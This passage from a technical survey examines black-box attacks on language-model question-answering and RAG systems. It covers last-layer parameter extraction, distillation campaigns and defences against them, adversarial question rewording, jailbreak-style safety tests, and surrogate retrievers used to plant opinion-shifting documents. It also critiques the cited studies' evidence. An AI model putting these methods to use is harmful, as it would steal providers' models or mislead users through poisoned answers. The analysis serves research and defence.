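An attacker can also train a surrogate on public data for the same task instead of copying the target. Na, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Q-FAKER*, build their attack this way without querying the target. Their surrogate is GPT-2, an old public language model, with a new output layer of about 1,000 parameters. They train that layer on a different dataset from the target's. To attack a text, they keep its first half and have GPT-2 write a new second half, using the surrogate's gradients to steer the wording towards a misclassification. The target receives only the finished text.

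Q-Faker was tested on classifiers for spam, sensitive information, disinformation and toxicity, with two datasets for each, but not on question answering. Results varied widely even between these similar tasks. Q-Faker succeeded in 54.6% and 43.3% of attempts on the two sensitive-information datasets, but in only 5.1% and 0.7% on the two spam datasets. Rival methods that could query the target up to ten times did worse on all four datasets.

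This would be hard to apply to question answering, because rewriting half of a question usually changes its correct answer, whereas a toxic message can stay toxic after the same treatment. Na and colleagues also acknowledge that the attacker must know the target's task. The idea of a surrogate that requires no queries does carry over, and attackers also use it against retrievers.

### Recovering one layer exactly

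None of these attacks revealed the victim model's parameters. Carlini and colleagues did recover some parameters from commercial language models, by exploiting a weakness in the models' last step.

That step converts the model's internal representation of the text so far into a number for each token in its vocabulary, called a logit. Write $g(p)$ for the representation of a prompt $p$, a vector of $h$ numbers, and $W$ for the last layer, a matrix with one row for each of the $l$ tokens and $h$ columns. Then

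$$z(p) = W\,g(p), \qquad \Pr(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The hidden width $h$ is much smaller than the vocabulary size $l$. In LLaMA 7B, whose parameters are public, $h$ is 4,096 and $l$ is 32,000, so all 32,000 entries of each logit vector are computed from the same 4,096 numbers.

Now send $n$ prompts and place the logit vectors side by side in a matrix $Q$:

$$Q = \big[\,z(p_1)\;\cdots\;z(p_n)\,\big] = W\,\big[\,g(p_1)\;\cdots\;g(p_n)\,\big].$$

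The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which no column is a linear combination of the others. A product can't have a higher rank than either of its factors, and $W$ has only $h$ columns, so the rank of $Q$ is at most $h$ however many prompts the attacker sends. With at least $h$ sufficiently varied prompts, the rank is almost always exactly $h$. The attacker therefore keeps sending prompts until every new vector is a linear combination of earlier ones, then counts the independent vectors to get the width $h$.

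Take an invented model with width two and five tokens, and suppose that three prompts have the representations $(1,2)$, $(3,1)$ and $(5,0)$:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\2&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&3&5\\2&1&0\\3&4&5\\0&5&10\\1&-2&-5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The attacker sees only $Q$. Its first two columns aren't multiples of each other, so the width is at least two. The third column is twice the second minus the first. The attacker can work out those two coefficients from the top two rows, and they also fit the other three. If the five logits were unrestricted, the coefficients would have no reason to fit those rows. Every further prompt will also give a combination of the first two columns, so the width is two.

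The same two columns nearly reveal the layer itself, because

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\\3&4\\0&5\\1&-2\end{pmatrix} = W\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The attacker knows the left side but not the small matrix $G$ on the right, which holds the hidden representations. More prompts cannot identify $G$, because a model with last layer $WG$ and representations $G^{-1}g(p)$ would produce exactly the same logits. The attacker therefore recovers $W$ only up to an unknown $h \times h$ transformation.

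With a real model, rounding errors make every column look slightly independent of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore compute the singular values of $Q$, which measure how much the columns vary in each independent direction, and look for the point where they drop sharply. This gave the width to within one on five of six public models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, for which they found 757 instead of the official 768, and inspection showed that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

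No commercial interface that they knew of returned full logit vectors, so they had to reconstruct them. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and also let users add a bias to chosen logits, a feature meant for steering the output. Adding a large bias $B$ to token $i$ forces it into the top five, next to the token $R$ that would have come first anyway. If the interface returns log-probabilities $y_i$ and $y_R$, then

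$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B,$$

because the normalizing term is the same for both and cancels. Each query reveals four such differences, and the attacker repeats the process for the rest of the vocabulary.

With OpenAI's permission, they tried this on five of its models that were available in January 2024.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
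| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | found but not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | found but not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. For ada and babbage, it also helped confirm that the recovered layers were nearly identical to the real ones after accounting for the unknown transformation.

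After being warned in advance, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The study discusses several such defenses. Forbidding users to combine logit bias with log-probabilities makes the attack about ten times as expensive, because the attacker must find each logit by adjusting biases until a different token comes first. Removing logit bias stops the published attacks, but some customers have legitimate uses for it. A provider could also add small random components to the last layer, which would make the model look wider than it is.

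The last layer holds only a small share of a model's parameters. In LLaMA 7B it would have about 131 million, less than 2% of the total. The earlier layers are not linear, so the rank argument doesn't apply to them, and Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for going further. Customers of a help desk that returns only text couldn't mount this attack, because they have access to neither log-probabilities nor logit bias. By contrast, hiding the probabilities hardly hurt a functional copy on BoolQ.

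### Distilling current models

Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that a developer can also target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often. Distilling a competitor's model without permission is a modern form of functional copying. An early case was Model Leeching, a 2023 attack. *JudgeStealer* describes it as distilling ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's behaviour on a single task into a smaller local model.

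In April 2025, *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) called it speculation that some laboratories trained commercial models on their competitors' outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) later accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused the same three companies and Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. China has publicly rejected such claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

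The most valuable outputs are now reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Providers often hide them because, as OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains, a trace can contain information that the final answer leaves out. A single query can reveal far more through a trace than through SQuAD 2.0's "no answer", since the trace can be a long worked solution. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign that began in July 2026 or earlier, in which the operators manipulated their exchanges with the models to get at the hidden reasoning, without breaking encryption or compromising a database.

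Nobody appears to have demonstrated a copy of a whole frontier model. Published attacks that aim for exact recovery of commercial language models recover no more than the last layer. The accusations of functional copying concern capabilities that went into other companies' models, and a student model can become much better at programming without answering most questions as its teacher would. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a student learned. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the result also depends on the computing power available for training. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the benefits "very jagged", with large gains in some skills, and says that most distillation uses a model to clean and refine existing data. Showing that a company had built a faithful copy would require comparing the two models'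 answers, including mistakes, over a wide range of questions.

### Defending against distillation

Providers can try to recognize distillation from their traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) builds on the observation that each query may look harmless while the evidence accumulates over many requests. Attackers can dilute that evidence by using more accounts. The campaigns that Anthropic described involved 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) proposes a defence against this kind of harvesting. *Let Them Steal* (2026) sets traps for attackers who try to use fewer queries, and treats that effort as their main vulnerability.

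A provider can also make the outputs worse training material, but this can make them less useful. Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues point out in *The Distillation Game* (2026) that the outputs that make a model useful can also make it easier to imitate. They argue for testing defences against a student model that adapts, for instance by giving more weight to the most valuable examples. Krishna and colleagues had similarly found in 2019 that both of their countermeasures worked against naive attackers but failed against attackers who expected them.

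In OpenAI's internal tests, automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning in 54.0% of attempts on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that its new methods cut the data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. That figure refers to reasoning tokens, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, so it is weak evidence of how much an attacker can still learn from ordinary answers.

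Nobody outside the companies seems to have verified either result. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, a French news report, notes that Anthropic doesn't know how long its protections will withstand new techniques. Legitimate customers also bear some of the cost. Anthropic puts its false-alarm rate below 0.1%, but since September 24, 2026, it has charged for some blocked requests even when the model returned nothing. According to Tom's Hardware, foreign developers have also been buying logs of conversations that other people held with the models through legitimate accounts, so some of the data no longer comes from queries that a provider could block.

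## Finding question wordings that make the system fail

Several attacks look for question wordings that turn a right answer into a wrong one. A help desk's customers could try this because they choose how to word their questions, even though they can't edit its documents. The wrong answer usually reaches only the attacker, but Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Assessing biomedical knowledge robustness in large language models by query-efficient sampling attacks* that ordinary users, such as clinicians consulting a language model, may also use such wordings by accident.

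The attacker starts with a question that the system answers correctly and makes a small change that should leave the right answer the same, such as a synonym or a typo. They send the changed question, score the reply, and keep the change if the score shows progress. They repeat this until the answer is wrong or the query budget runs out.

If the interface shows probabilities, the score can be the probability of the right answer $a^*$, which the attacker tries to lower. Many methods first delete each word $w$ from the question $x$ to see how much it matters:

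$$I(w) = \Pr(a^* \mid x) - \Pr(a^* \mid x \setminus w).$$

Suppose the question is "When did the old bridge open?" and the system gives the right answer a probability of 0.95. Deleting "old" lowers this to 0.93 and deleting "bridge" lowers it to 0.40, so the attacker replaces "bridge" first. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SEP-Attack* that deleting a word alters the context, which distorts the estimate of the word's importance. Another problem is that the words whose deletion lowers the probability most are often the ones that determine what the question is asking.

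An attacker who sees only answers has no such score to follow. They can try many different changes, or they can start with a heavily altered text that already makes the system fail and work back toward the original, as the Boundary Attack does with images.

### Substituting names in medical questions

Xian and colleagues attacked models that answer multiple-choice medical exam questions and return only their choice. They replaced one drug or disease name in a wrong option with another name of the same kind, leaving the question and the right option unchanged. The replacements came from lists of over 2,300 drugs and 9,800 diseases. An attempt succeeded if the model's choice went from right to wrong after the change.

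With thousands of possible names and only a few queries, the attacker has to decide which names to try. Xian and colleagues drew them at random, with probabilities that depended on how similar each name was to the right answer. If $h_j$ is the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the embeddings of name $j$ and the right answer, the probability of drawing that name is

$$p_j = \frac{h_j^{\,n}}{\sum_i h_i^{\,n}}.$$

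The exponent $n$ sets whether the attacker prefers names close to the right answer or far from it. Suppose three names are at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 from the right answer. With $n = 0$, each has a one-in-three chance of being tried. With $n = -2$, the chances are about 76%, 19% and 5%, so the attacker mostly tries the closest name. Setting $n = 2$ reverses these chances, so it mostly tries the farthest.

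The table gives success rates on disease questions from MedQA-USMLE, a set of questions for American medical students. "Nearby" means a negative $n$.

| Model | Accuracy before the attack | One query, random name | One query, nearby name | Eight queries, random names | Eight queries, nearby names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-UL2 | 39.6% | 10.1% | 15.7% | 25.8% | 34.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.3% | 8.6% | 11.5% | – | – |
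| MedAlpaca-7B | 49.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| JSL-MedLlama-3-8B | 77.1% | 9.5% | 18.5% | – | – |

These must be shares of the questions each model first answered correctly, because some rates in the study are higher than the model's original accuracy. For MedAlpaca, eight nearby names would therefore reduce accuracy from 49.8% to about 35%.

Trying eight random names per question fooled MedAlpaca 21.7% of the time. If each name had an independent 8.4% chance of working on every question, eight would succeed about 50% of the time, so some questions must be much easier to break than others. With budgets of up to 100 queries, success rose quickly at first and then levelled off.

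Xian and colleagues also tested DiscreteZOO, which uses some of its queries to estimate the direction in which to change a name. With eight queries, their sampling method had the highest success rate in 13 of 16 comparisons. However, they had tuned $n$ by running the attack with many values, and the eight queries don't include the ones used for tuning.

Some of the highest attack success rates are weak evidence about medical knowledge. The rate for Flan-T5-xl was 61.7% on disease questions from another exam set, but its accuracy there was only 26.1% before the attack. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so most of its right answers may have been lucky guesses. The method also requires the attacker to know the right answer and write the options, and a help desk customer who types an open question has no options to alter.

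### Training an attacker on the target's responses

The sampling attack is the same for every model except for the choice of $n$. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead train a small model to find changes that work on a particular target. Their main test is language inference, in which the target classifies how a premise relates to a hypothesis, for example whether the first implies the second. This task resembles multiple-choice question answering because the target picks from a few fixed labels.

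The attacker model is BERT with about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters left open to training. It proposes replacements for randomly chosen tokens, and the target returns its confidence $C$ in the correct label $y$. The reward for changing text $x$ into $x'$ is

$$r = \alpha\,[\,C(y \mid x) - C(y \mid x')\,] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sim}(x,x'),$$

where sim is an automatic measure of similar meaning. Training makes replacements with high rewards more likely. During the attack itself, the method ranks the hypothesis's tokens by deletion, picks the top three, and tries up to 40 replacements for each until the target changes its label.

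| Test set | RL-ATTACK | The same attack without training | Best answer-only attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | 2.0% (13 queries) | 5.7% (18) | 1.3% (1,000) |
| MNLI, matched | 0.9% (15) | 3.0% (14) | 2.9% (1,000) |
| MNLI, mismatched | 0.8% (16) | 2.1% (32) | 1.7% (1,000) |

The percentages are the target's accuracy after the attack, and the query counts are averages per text. The results are for a BERT classifier, an old kind of model. Most of the drop in accuracy didn't depend on training, since the untrained attacker already reduced accuracy to between 2% and 6%. The counts leave out the queries used for training, which Chen and colleagues consider minor because they trained on cheap local models. Those queries would matter more with a paid service that monitors its traffic.

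The last column suggests that an attacker who can see the target's probabilities needs far fewer queries. The answer-only attacks did about as well but used 1,000 queries instead of 13 to 16. Chen and colleagues warn that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because the budgets differed as well as the feedback.

They report separate results for what they call generative question answering, which tests whether language models refuse harmful requests rather than whether they answer factual questions correctly. Two automated judges rated the safety of replies from three models. RL-ATTACK left fewer safe replies than PAIR, a strong earlier method, in four of the six pairings of model and judge. Which attack did better could depend on the judge. For GPT-5.4-mini, one judge rated 92.6% of replies safe under RL-ATTACK and 77.6% under PAIR, while the other rated 84.0% and 97.0% safe.

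This part also doesn't test learning from the target, because Chen and colleagues trained the attacker on a safety classifier. They left out more advanced commercial models because providers ban accounts after even a few such requests, which also limits this kind of search.

### Asking the model how sure it is

An interface that hides probabilities may still let a user ask the model for a confidence figure, such as "B, 80%". In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) adapted older probability-based attacks to use this stated confidence as the search score, keeping changes that lowered it. They also tried adding random typos and randomly replacing, swapping or removing words.

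They tested 200 questions from each of three sets on Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with four ways of asking for confidence. These are the results for two of the attacks, averaged over all the combinations.

| Attack | Questions on which confidence fell | Average fall on those questions | Right answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synonyms, most important words first | 29.3% | 18.5 points | 22.2% | 34.9% |
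| Random word edits | 42.5% | 17.6 points | 42.0% | 74.0% |

A smaller set of attacks targeted larger models. One that included typos lowered GPT-4o's stated confidence on 46.7% of questions and changed 25.0% of its right answers.

A model's stated confidence is a much poorer guide for a search than the probability it assigns to an answer. If the probability of the right answer falls far enough, another answer must overtake it, but stated confidence can drop from 90% to 60% without the answer changing. Stated confidence also often doesn't move. When GPT-3.5 gave just an answer and a confidence on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, swapping in synonyms lowered its stated confidence for only 3.5% of questions. When it also rated each step of its reasoning, synonyms lowered its confidence for 44.5%.

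Attacks can also reduce accuracy with little effect on stated confidence. Obadinma and Zhu tried existing adversarial examples that were not designed to affect confidence. Accuracy fell, but stated confidence dropped by at most 5%, so a user couldn't rely on the stated confidence as a warning of wrong answers.

The changes in answers weren't all harmful. When GPT-3.5 reasoned before answering yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, random edits changed 29.5% of its right answers and 85.2% of its wrong ones. If every change was between yes and no, each changed wrong answer became right. In that case, the edits corrected more answers than they spoiled unless the model was originally right on more than about 74% of questions. These results are better evidence that the answers were unstable than that the attacker could steer the model into error.

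### Whether the right answer is still the same

The main objection to this approach is that a changed question may have a different right answer, and a system that gives the new answer hasn't failed. For example, removing a word at random can remove "not".

Write $A(x)$ for the set of acceptable answers to a question $x$, and $f(x)$ for the system's answer. A change from $x$ to $x'$ is fair if $A(x') = A(x)$. The attacker has found a real failure if

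$$f(x) \in A(x) \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \notin A(x').$$

A study that only compares the system's reply to the reworded question with the original answer key tests whether $f(x') \notin A(x)$. This test reliably identifies wrong replies only when the rewording doesn't change which answers are correct.

Suppose the correct answer to "When did the town's bridge open?" is 1931. Rewording the question as "In what year did the town's bridge open?" keeps its meaning, so a system that now answers 1948 has failed. Replacing "bridge" with "crossing", which a thesaurus might well list as a synonym, can change the meaning. If the town had a ferry before the bridge, and the ferry began in 1880, then 1880 is a reasonable answer to "When did the town's crossing open?" An automatic comparison with 1931 would wrongly count that answer as a success for the attacker.

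The same problem arises when the attacker changes only the options. Xian and colleagues describe a successful attack that used "diabetes" as a wrong option when the correct answer was "diabetes II". Anyone with type 2 diabetes has diabetes, so the new option is arguably correct, if less specific. Replacing a wrong option with an unrelated disease would be fair.

Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA*, studied systems that answer from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. This let them translate each reworded question into a formal database query and check whether it still returned the same answer. The other three studies relied on weaker checks.

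| Study | What the attack changes | How the study checked meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Xian and colleagues | A name in one wrong option | The new name is of the same type and isn't identical to the right answer |
| Chen and colleagues, language inference | Up to three tokens of the hypothesis | Automatic sentence similarity, which averaged 0.65 to 0.73 |
| Obadinma and Zhu | Words or characters in the question | Similarity to the original above a set threshold |
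| Kumar and Mishra | The question's structure, or the phrase for a relation | Same answer from the graph, automatic similarity, and manual inspection of 500 samples per attack |

Chen and colleagues' reward includes a term for similar meaning, but they set $\alpha = 1$ in the final version, which removes it. Instead, they rely on changing few tokens to preserve the meaning. Even a high similarity score wouldn't show that the correct answer is unchanged, because the score compares whole texts. One changed word counts for less in a long question, even if the answer depends on it. For this reason, Xian and colleagues found higher similarity in whichever of their two question sets had longer questions.

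Even a small change in wording can be unfair. Kumar and Mishra's rules forbade replacing "won" with "shortlisted for", which admits more answers, or "official language" with "spoken language". They had a language model write the new questions under these rules, but about 6% still failed the check against the graph.

A rate of 6% would matter little if the attacker tried one wording per question, but a search continues until the answer changes. If each new wording has an independent 6% chance of having a different right answer, the chance that at least one of eight wordings does is $1 - 0.94^8$, or about 39%, and with 16 wordings it is 63%. A perfect system would change its answer for those wordings, so an automatic score could report a success rate of 39% or more against a system that never made a mistake. The share of reported failures that are unfair would rise as the system improved. When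 a long search produces a high success rate, someone therefore needs to check the successful questions themselves, because a random sample of all the attempted changes would understate how many of the successes are unfair.

### Tracing a failure through a knowledge-graph system

Kumar and Mishra also tried to find where in the system the failures began. Their main target, GNN-RAG, works in four stages. An entity linker identifies the people, places or things named in the question. A retrieval step collects a subgraph, the part of the graph around those entities. A neural network picks likely answers from the subgraph, and a language model writes the reply.

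They reworded each question in two ways. One restructures the question, for instance by reversing the order of its steps. "Which county contains the town whose bridge opened in 1931?" might become "A bridge opened in 1931 in a certain town; which county contains that town?" The other replaces the phrase for a relation, such as "contains", with a synonym. Each question got only one new wording of each kind, so there was no search for wordings that made the system fail.

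They ran each reworded question twice to separate the stages. The first run used the whole system. In the second, they gave the later stages the subgraph retrieved for the original question, so the rewording could affect only what happened after retrieval. The table shows accuracy on two standard question sets.

| Test | ComplexWebQuestions | WebQSP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original questions | 52.9% | 74.3% |
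| Restructured, whole system | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Restructured, original subgraph | 52.8% | 69.7% |
| Relation synonym, whole system | 20.3% | 51.0% |
| Relation synonym, original subgraph | 51.7% | 70.6% |

Given the original subgraph, the later stages handled the new wordings almost as well as the old ones. Kumar and Mishra therefore attribute 52.08 of the 52.22 percentage points lost on restructured ComplexWebQuestions to retrieval. The right answer was in 74% of the retrieved subgraphs, but usually without the chain of facts connecting it to the entities in the question.

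The drop in accuracy to almost zero, however, is hard to attribute to wording alone. Kumar and Mishra kept the original question when a rewrite failed the checks, so about 473 questions (13.4%) in the restructured ComplexWebQuestions set were unchanged. At its original accuracy, the system should have answered about 250 of these correctly, but it got only 24 right in the entire set of 3,531.

The drop with relation synonyms most likely occurred because the runs started from different entities. Kumar and Mishra attribute it to a difference between subgraphs built from the correct entities and subgraphs built from the entities the automatic linker chose. If the original questions came with the correct entities and the reworded ones didn't, much of the drop would have occurred without any rewording. A fair comparison would run the original questions through the same linker.

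Other systems' scores fell much less. On MetaQA, a set of film questions with its own graph, restructuring the questions lowered the score of a version of GNN-RAG by 6.9 points. EPR-KGQA, which retrieves facts by matching patterns, still had 59.2% accuracy on the restructured ComplexWebQuestions.

The attack requires only the ability to send a question. For the tracing, Kumar and Mishra ran the system themselves, inspected its subgraphs, replaced one subgraph with another, and had the correct entities and answers for comparison. An outsider querying a hosted service can do none of this and sees only that one wording got a right answer and another got a wrong one.

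### What an outsider can conclude from a failure

Such a pair shows that the system's answer depends on wording when it shouldn't, provided both wordings have the same right answer and the results are repeatable. Repetition matters because a service may vary its answers to the same question. A service that is wrong a tenth of the time, regardless of wording, has about an 81% chance of giving at least one wrong answer when asked the same question 16 times.

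The pair of wordings also shows that the system can produce the right answer, so the fact isn't simply missing. It doesn't show how often ordinary users would run into the problem, because the attack looks for the worst wording it can find. It also doesn't identify the cause. In a RAG system, the new wording may have changed the search query the system wrote, the passages it retrieved, or whether it searched at all. The language model may also have received the same passages and used them differently.

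Even access to the model's parameters doesn't necessarily settle the question. In one of Xian and colleagues' examples, changing a drug name in option C moved the model from the correct option, B, to option D, which they hadn't changed. They then computed Shapley values, which estimate how much each word contributed to the model's choice and, for these models, require the parameters. The values shifted with the answer and made the wrong choice look as well supported as the right one had.

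An outsider can narrow down the cause more easily when the interface shows its sources. If the right and wrong answers cite different passages, the wording probably affected retrieval. If they cite the same passages, the error more likely came from the language model, although the citations may not include everything the model received.

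## Influencing which documents are retrieved without seeing the retriever

An attacker who can add documents to the corpus to change other people's answers still needs some idea of what the hidden retriever ranks highly. The attacker can train a surrogate retriever on the passages that the system returns, then revise a document until the surrogate ranks it high enough. Alternatively, the attacker can plant a document, ask the question, and learn from whether the answer changes.

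### How a surrogate retriever learns

A surrogate retriever usually starts as BERT, a public language model also used to copy reading-comprehension systems. The attacker sends the target a set of training questions and records which passages it returns. For each question, the returned passages are positives, which the surrogate should rank high. Passages on the same subject that the target ranked lower or left out are hard negatives, and passages on other subjects are random negatives.

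Training adjusts the surrogate to reduce a contrastive loss, a number that is small when the positives score well above the negatives. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SentAttack*, define the surrogate's score as $s(q,d) = \exp(e_q \cdot e_d/\tau)$, where $e_q$ and $e_d$ are its embeddings of the question and the document, and the constant $\tau$ sets how strongly differences count. For each training question, let $S_+$, $S_h$ and $S_r$ be the summed scores of the positives, the near misses and the random negatives. The loss for that question is

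$$\ell = -\ln\frac{S_+}{S_+ + S_h + S_r},$$

and training lowers its average over all the training questions.

In the bridge example, the system returns passages A and B, which date the opening to 1931, and leaves out passage C, about the ferry. Use A as the positive, C as the near miss and a bread recipe as the random negative, and set $\tau = 1$. Suppose the products $e_q \cdot e_d$ are 2.0 for A, 2.5 for C and 0.5 for the recipe, so the surrogate wrongly prefers the ferry. The loss is

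$$-\ln\frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{2.0}+e^{2.5}+e^{0.5}} = -\ln 0.348 \approx 1.06.$$

If training moves the three products to 3.0, 1.5 and 0.0, the fraction rises to 0.786 and the loss falls to 0.24.

The surrogate learns mostly from the near miss. When $\tau = 1$, the slope of the loss with respect to a negative's product is that negative's share of the denominator. At the start, this share is 0.57 for the ferry passage and 0.08 for the recipe, so training pushes the ferry passage down about seven times as hard. Once the surrogate can distinguish passages about bridges from bread recipes, more recipes add almost nothing to its training, so an attacker needs a supply of near misses.

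Adding the same amount to all three products would leave the loss unchanged, so the surrogate learns an order rather than the target's actual scores. An order is enough for the attacker, who can score passage B on the surrogate and revise a planted passage until it scores higher. Whether the planted passage also ranks above B on the target depends on how closely the two orders match.

### From a thousand results to ten

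The method comes from web search. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked a pipeline in which a dense retriever, which compares embeddings, produced a list and a second model reranked it. Their attacker saw the final ranking of 100 documents, or 1,000 when the corpus consisted of shorter passages. The attacker used the top result as the positive example, the results below it as near misses, and results for other questions as random negatives.

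The attack then used gradients through the surrogate to pick the most influential words in a chosen document, and replaced up to 50 of them with synonyms. The replacements moved the document's embedding towards those of the documents already on the list. The table shows how often a random mix of documents from outside the top 100 got onto the list.

| Attack | Reached the top 100 | Reached the top 10 |
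| --- | --- | --- |
| Synonyms, prepared on the surrogate | 69.9% | 31.2% |
| Synonyms, prepared on the target retriever itself | 71.1% | 33.3% |
| Overwriting part of the document with words from the question | 61.1% | 27.1% |

Attacking through the surrogate worked almost as well as having the target's parameters, but only modestly better than keyword stuffing, an old technique that needs no model. The main difference was that keyword stuffing was much easier to notice. Annotators judged 82% of the documents with synonyms to be unaltered, compared with 85% of the documents that were in fact unaltered and only 6% of the stuffed ones.

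A question answering system rarely returns 1,000 passages. Wei and colleagues assume a ranked list of ten, which holds few near misses, so they submit each returned document as a new query and use the results. This takes 11 queries per training question and can return another hundred documents. To promote a document, they append a retrieved document on the question's topic, then replace words with synonyms.

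Appending helped most with documents that started far down the ranking. It moved 34.9% of those from outside the top 1,000 into the top ten, compared with 24.4% for the method of Liu and colleagues. But almost all the results for the older method match those in the 2023 study to the decimal, although one study sampled 300 questions and the other 500. Wei and colleagues seem to have copied the old figures instead of running the old attack on their own questions.

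Their figures are also inconsistent. The attack put 55.4% of the easy documents, 51.9% of the medium ones and 34.9% of the hard ones into the top ten, but only 36.1% of a random mixture of all three. Equal parts would give 47.4%. Unequal parts can't explain the result either. A rate of 36.1% would require at least 93% of the mixture to be hard documents, but 75.4% of the mixture reached the top 100, which would require about half or more of it to be easy or medium.

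The study measures retrieval but not the system's answers. This limitation matters more than usual because the appended text is a real document about the question's topic and may well contain the correct answer. Planting it could put that answer in the model's input along with the attacker's claim.

### When the interface shows only answers

A help desk that returns only answers gives the attacker no list of retrieved documents to learn from. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FlippedRAG*, get around this by asking the system to include the retrieved text in its reply. When they tried this on ChatGPT with web search in March 2025, it repeated passages that matched the linked pages word for word. They used such passages in the same kind of contrastive loss. They also tested two ways of detecting these requests and found that small changes in wording made detection much less likely.

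The method depends on this disclosure, so an operator who reliably prevents it removes the surrogate's training data. The request for disclosure may also distort the data. If the system searches with everything the user typed, it retrieves passages for the question and the request together, and these may differ from the passages the question alone would retrieve.

Chen and colleagues tried to change opinions rather than facts. They ran their own RAG systems on about 500,000 documents, keeping the top three passages, and chose 30 controversial topics from ProCon, a website that collects arguments for and against. For each topic, they took 3 to 10 documents with the view they wanted to promote and put a short machine-written phrase in front of each. They counted an attempt as successful if another language model judged that the system's answer had moved to that view.

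After training, the surrogates ranked documents about as well as the targets but shared only 57% to 63% of their top ten results. The surrogate for a retriever called Contriever scored 70.0 on a standard measure of ranking quality, against Contriever's 67.7, while sharing 63% of its top ten results. The copied reading-comprehension models were similarly accurate without being very faithful to their targets.

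The next table gives the number of topics, out of 30, on which the attack succeeded when the answering model was Llama-3. "Before" means the attacker used the surrogate as downloaded, already trained to rank web passages, and "after" means the attacker had trained it further on the target's results.

| Target retriever | Towards "pro", before | Towards "pro", after | Towards "con", before | Towards "con", after |
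| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contriever | 13 | 16 | 12 | 16 |
| Co-Condenser | 7 | 13 | 6 | 10 |
| ANCE | 13 | 16 | 9 | 11 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 7 | 9 | 7 | 12 |

Success rates were higher with training on the target's results in all eight comparisons, and the overall rate rose from 31% to 43%. Each comparison is weak evidence on its own because the differences are only two to six topics, and the unattacked system changed its opinion on about two topics when asked twice. The eight comparisons also share the same 30 topics. Still, the training likely helped, since all the differences point the same way.

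Attacks could also succeed without the surrogate. With Contriever and Llama-3, PoisonedRAG, which puts the question itself into each planted document, succeeded on 57% of topics when pushing answers towards "pro" and 67% when pushing them towards "con". FlippedRAG reached 53% in both directions, although one table in the study gives 63% for "pro". Like keyword stuffing, PoisonedRAG was much easier to detect. At a setting that flagged 7.2% of ordinary documents, a spam detector flagged 98.0% of PoisonedRAG's documents and 24.8% of FlippedRAG's.

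The manipulated answers also influenced people. Participants who read them rated their support for medical aid in dying at 2.66 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.70 in a control group. BERT remains a common surrogate for such attacks. *DiscourseFlip* (2026), for example, uses it against targets that include a Qwen3 embedding model.

### One planted document among 8.8 million

ReGENT, by Song and colleagues, uses a surrogate to plant one document per question. They tested it on 100 factual questions with a corpus of 8.8 million web passages, and on 100 ProCon topics with a corpus of about 2,000 documents. The system kept three documents for each question.

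They trained the surrogate in two stages. The first used the documents that the system disclosed as positives and random documents as negatives. For the second, they ran the half-trained surrogate over the corpus, which their attacker can read, and took as near misses the documents in its top 20 that the target had left out of its top three. A further loss then required a margin between the groups. For the lowest-ranked returned document $d_k$ and a near miss $d_h$, one term is

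$$\max\big(0,\; m - [R(q,d_k) - R(q,d_h)]\big),$$

where $R$ is the surrogate's relevance score. If the margin $m$ is 0.2 and the two documents score 0.6 and 0.5, the term is 0.1, and it reaches zero once the gap is 0.2. Other terms require the three returned documents to be in the right order. The stated threat model says that the attacker can't see that order, although the request for disclosure asks for it.

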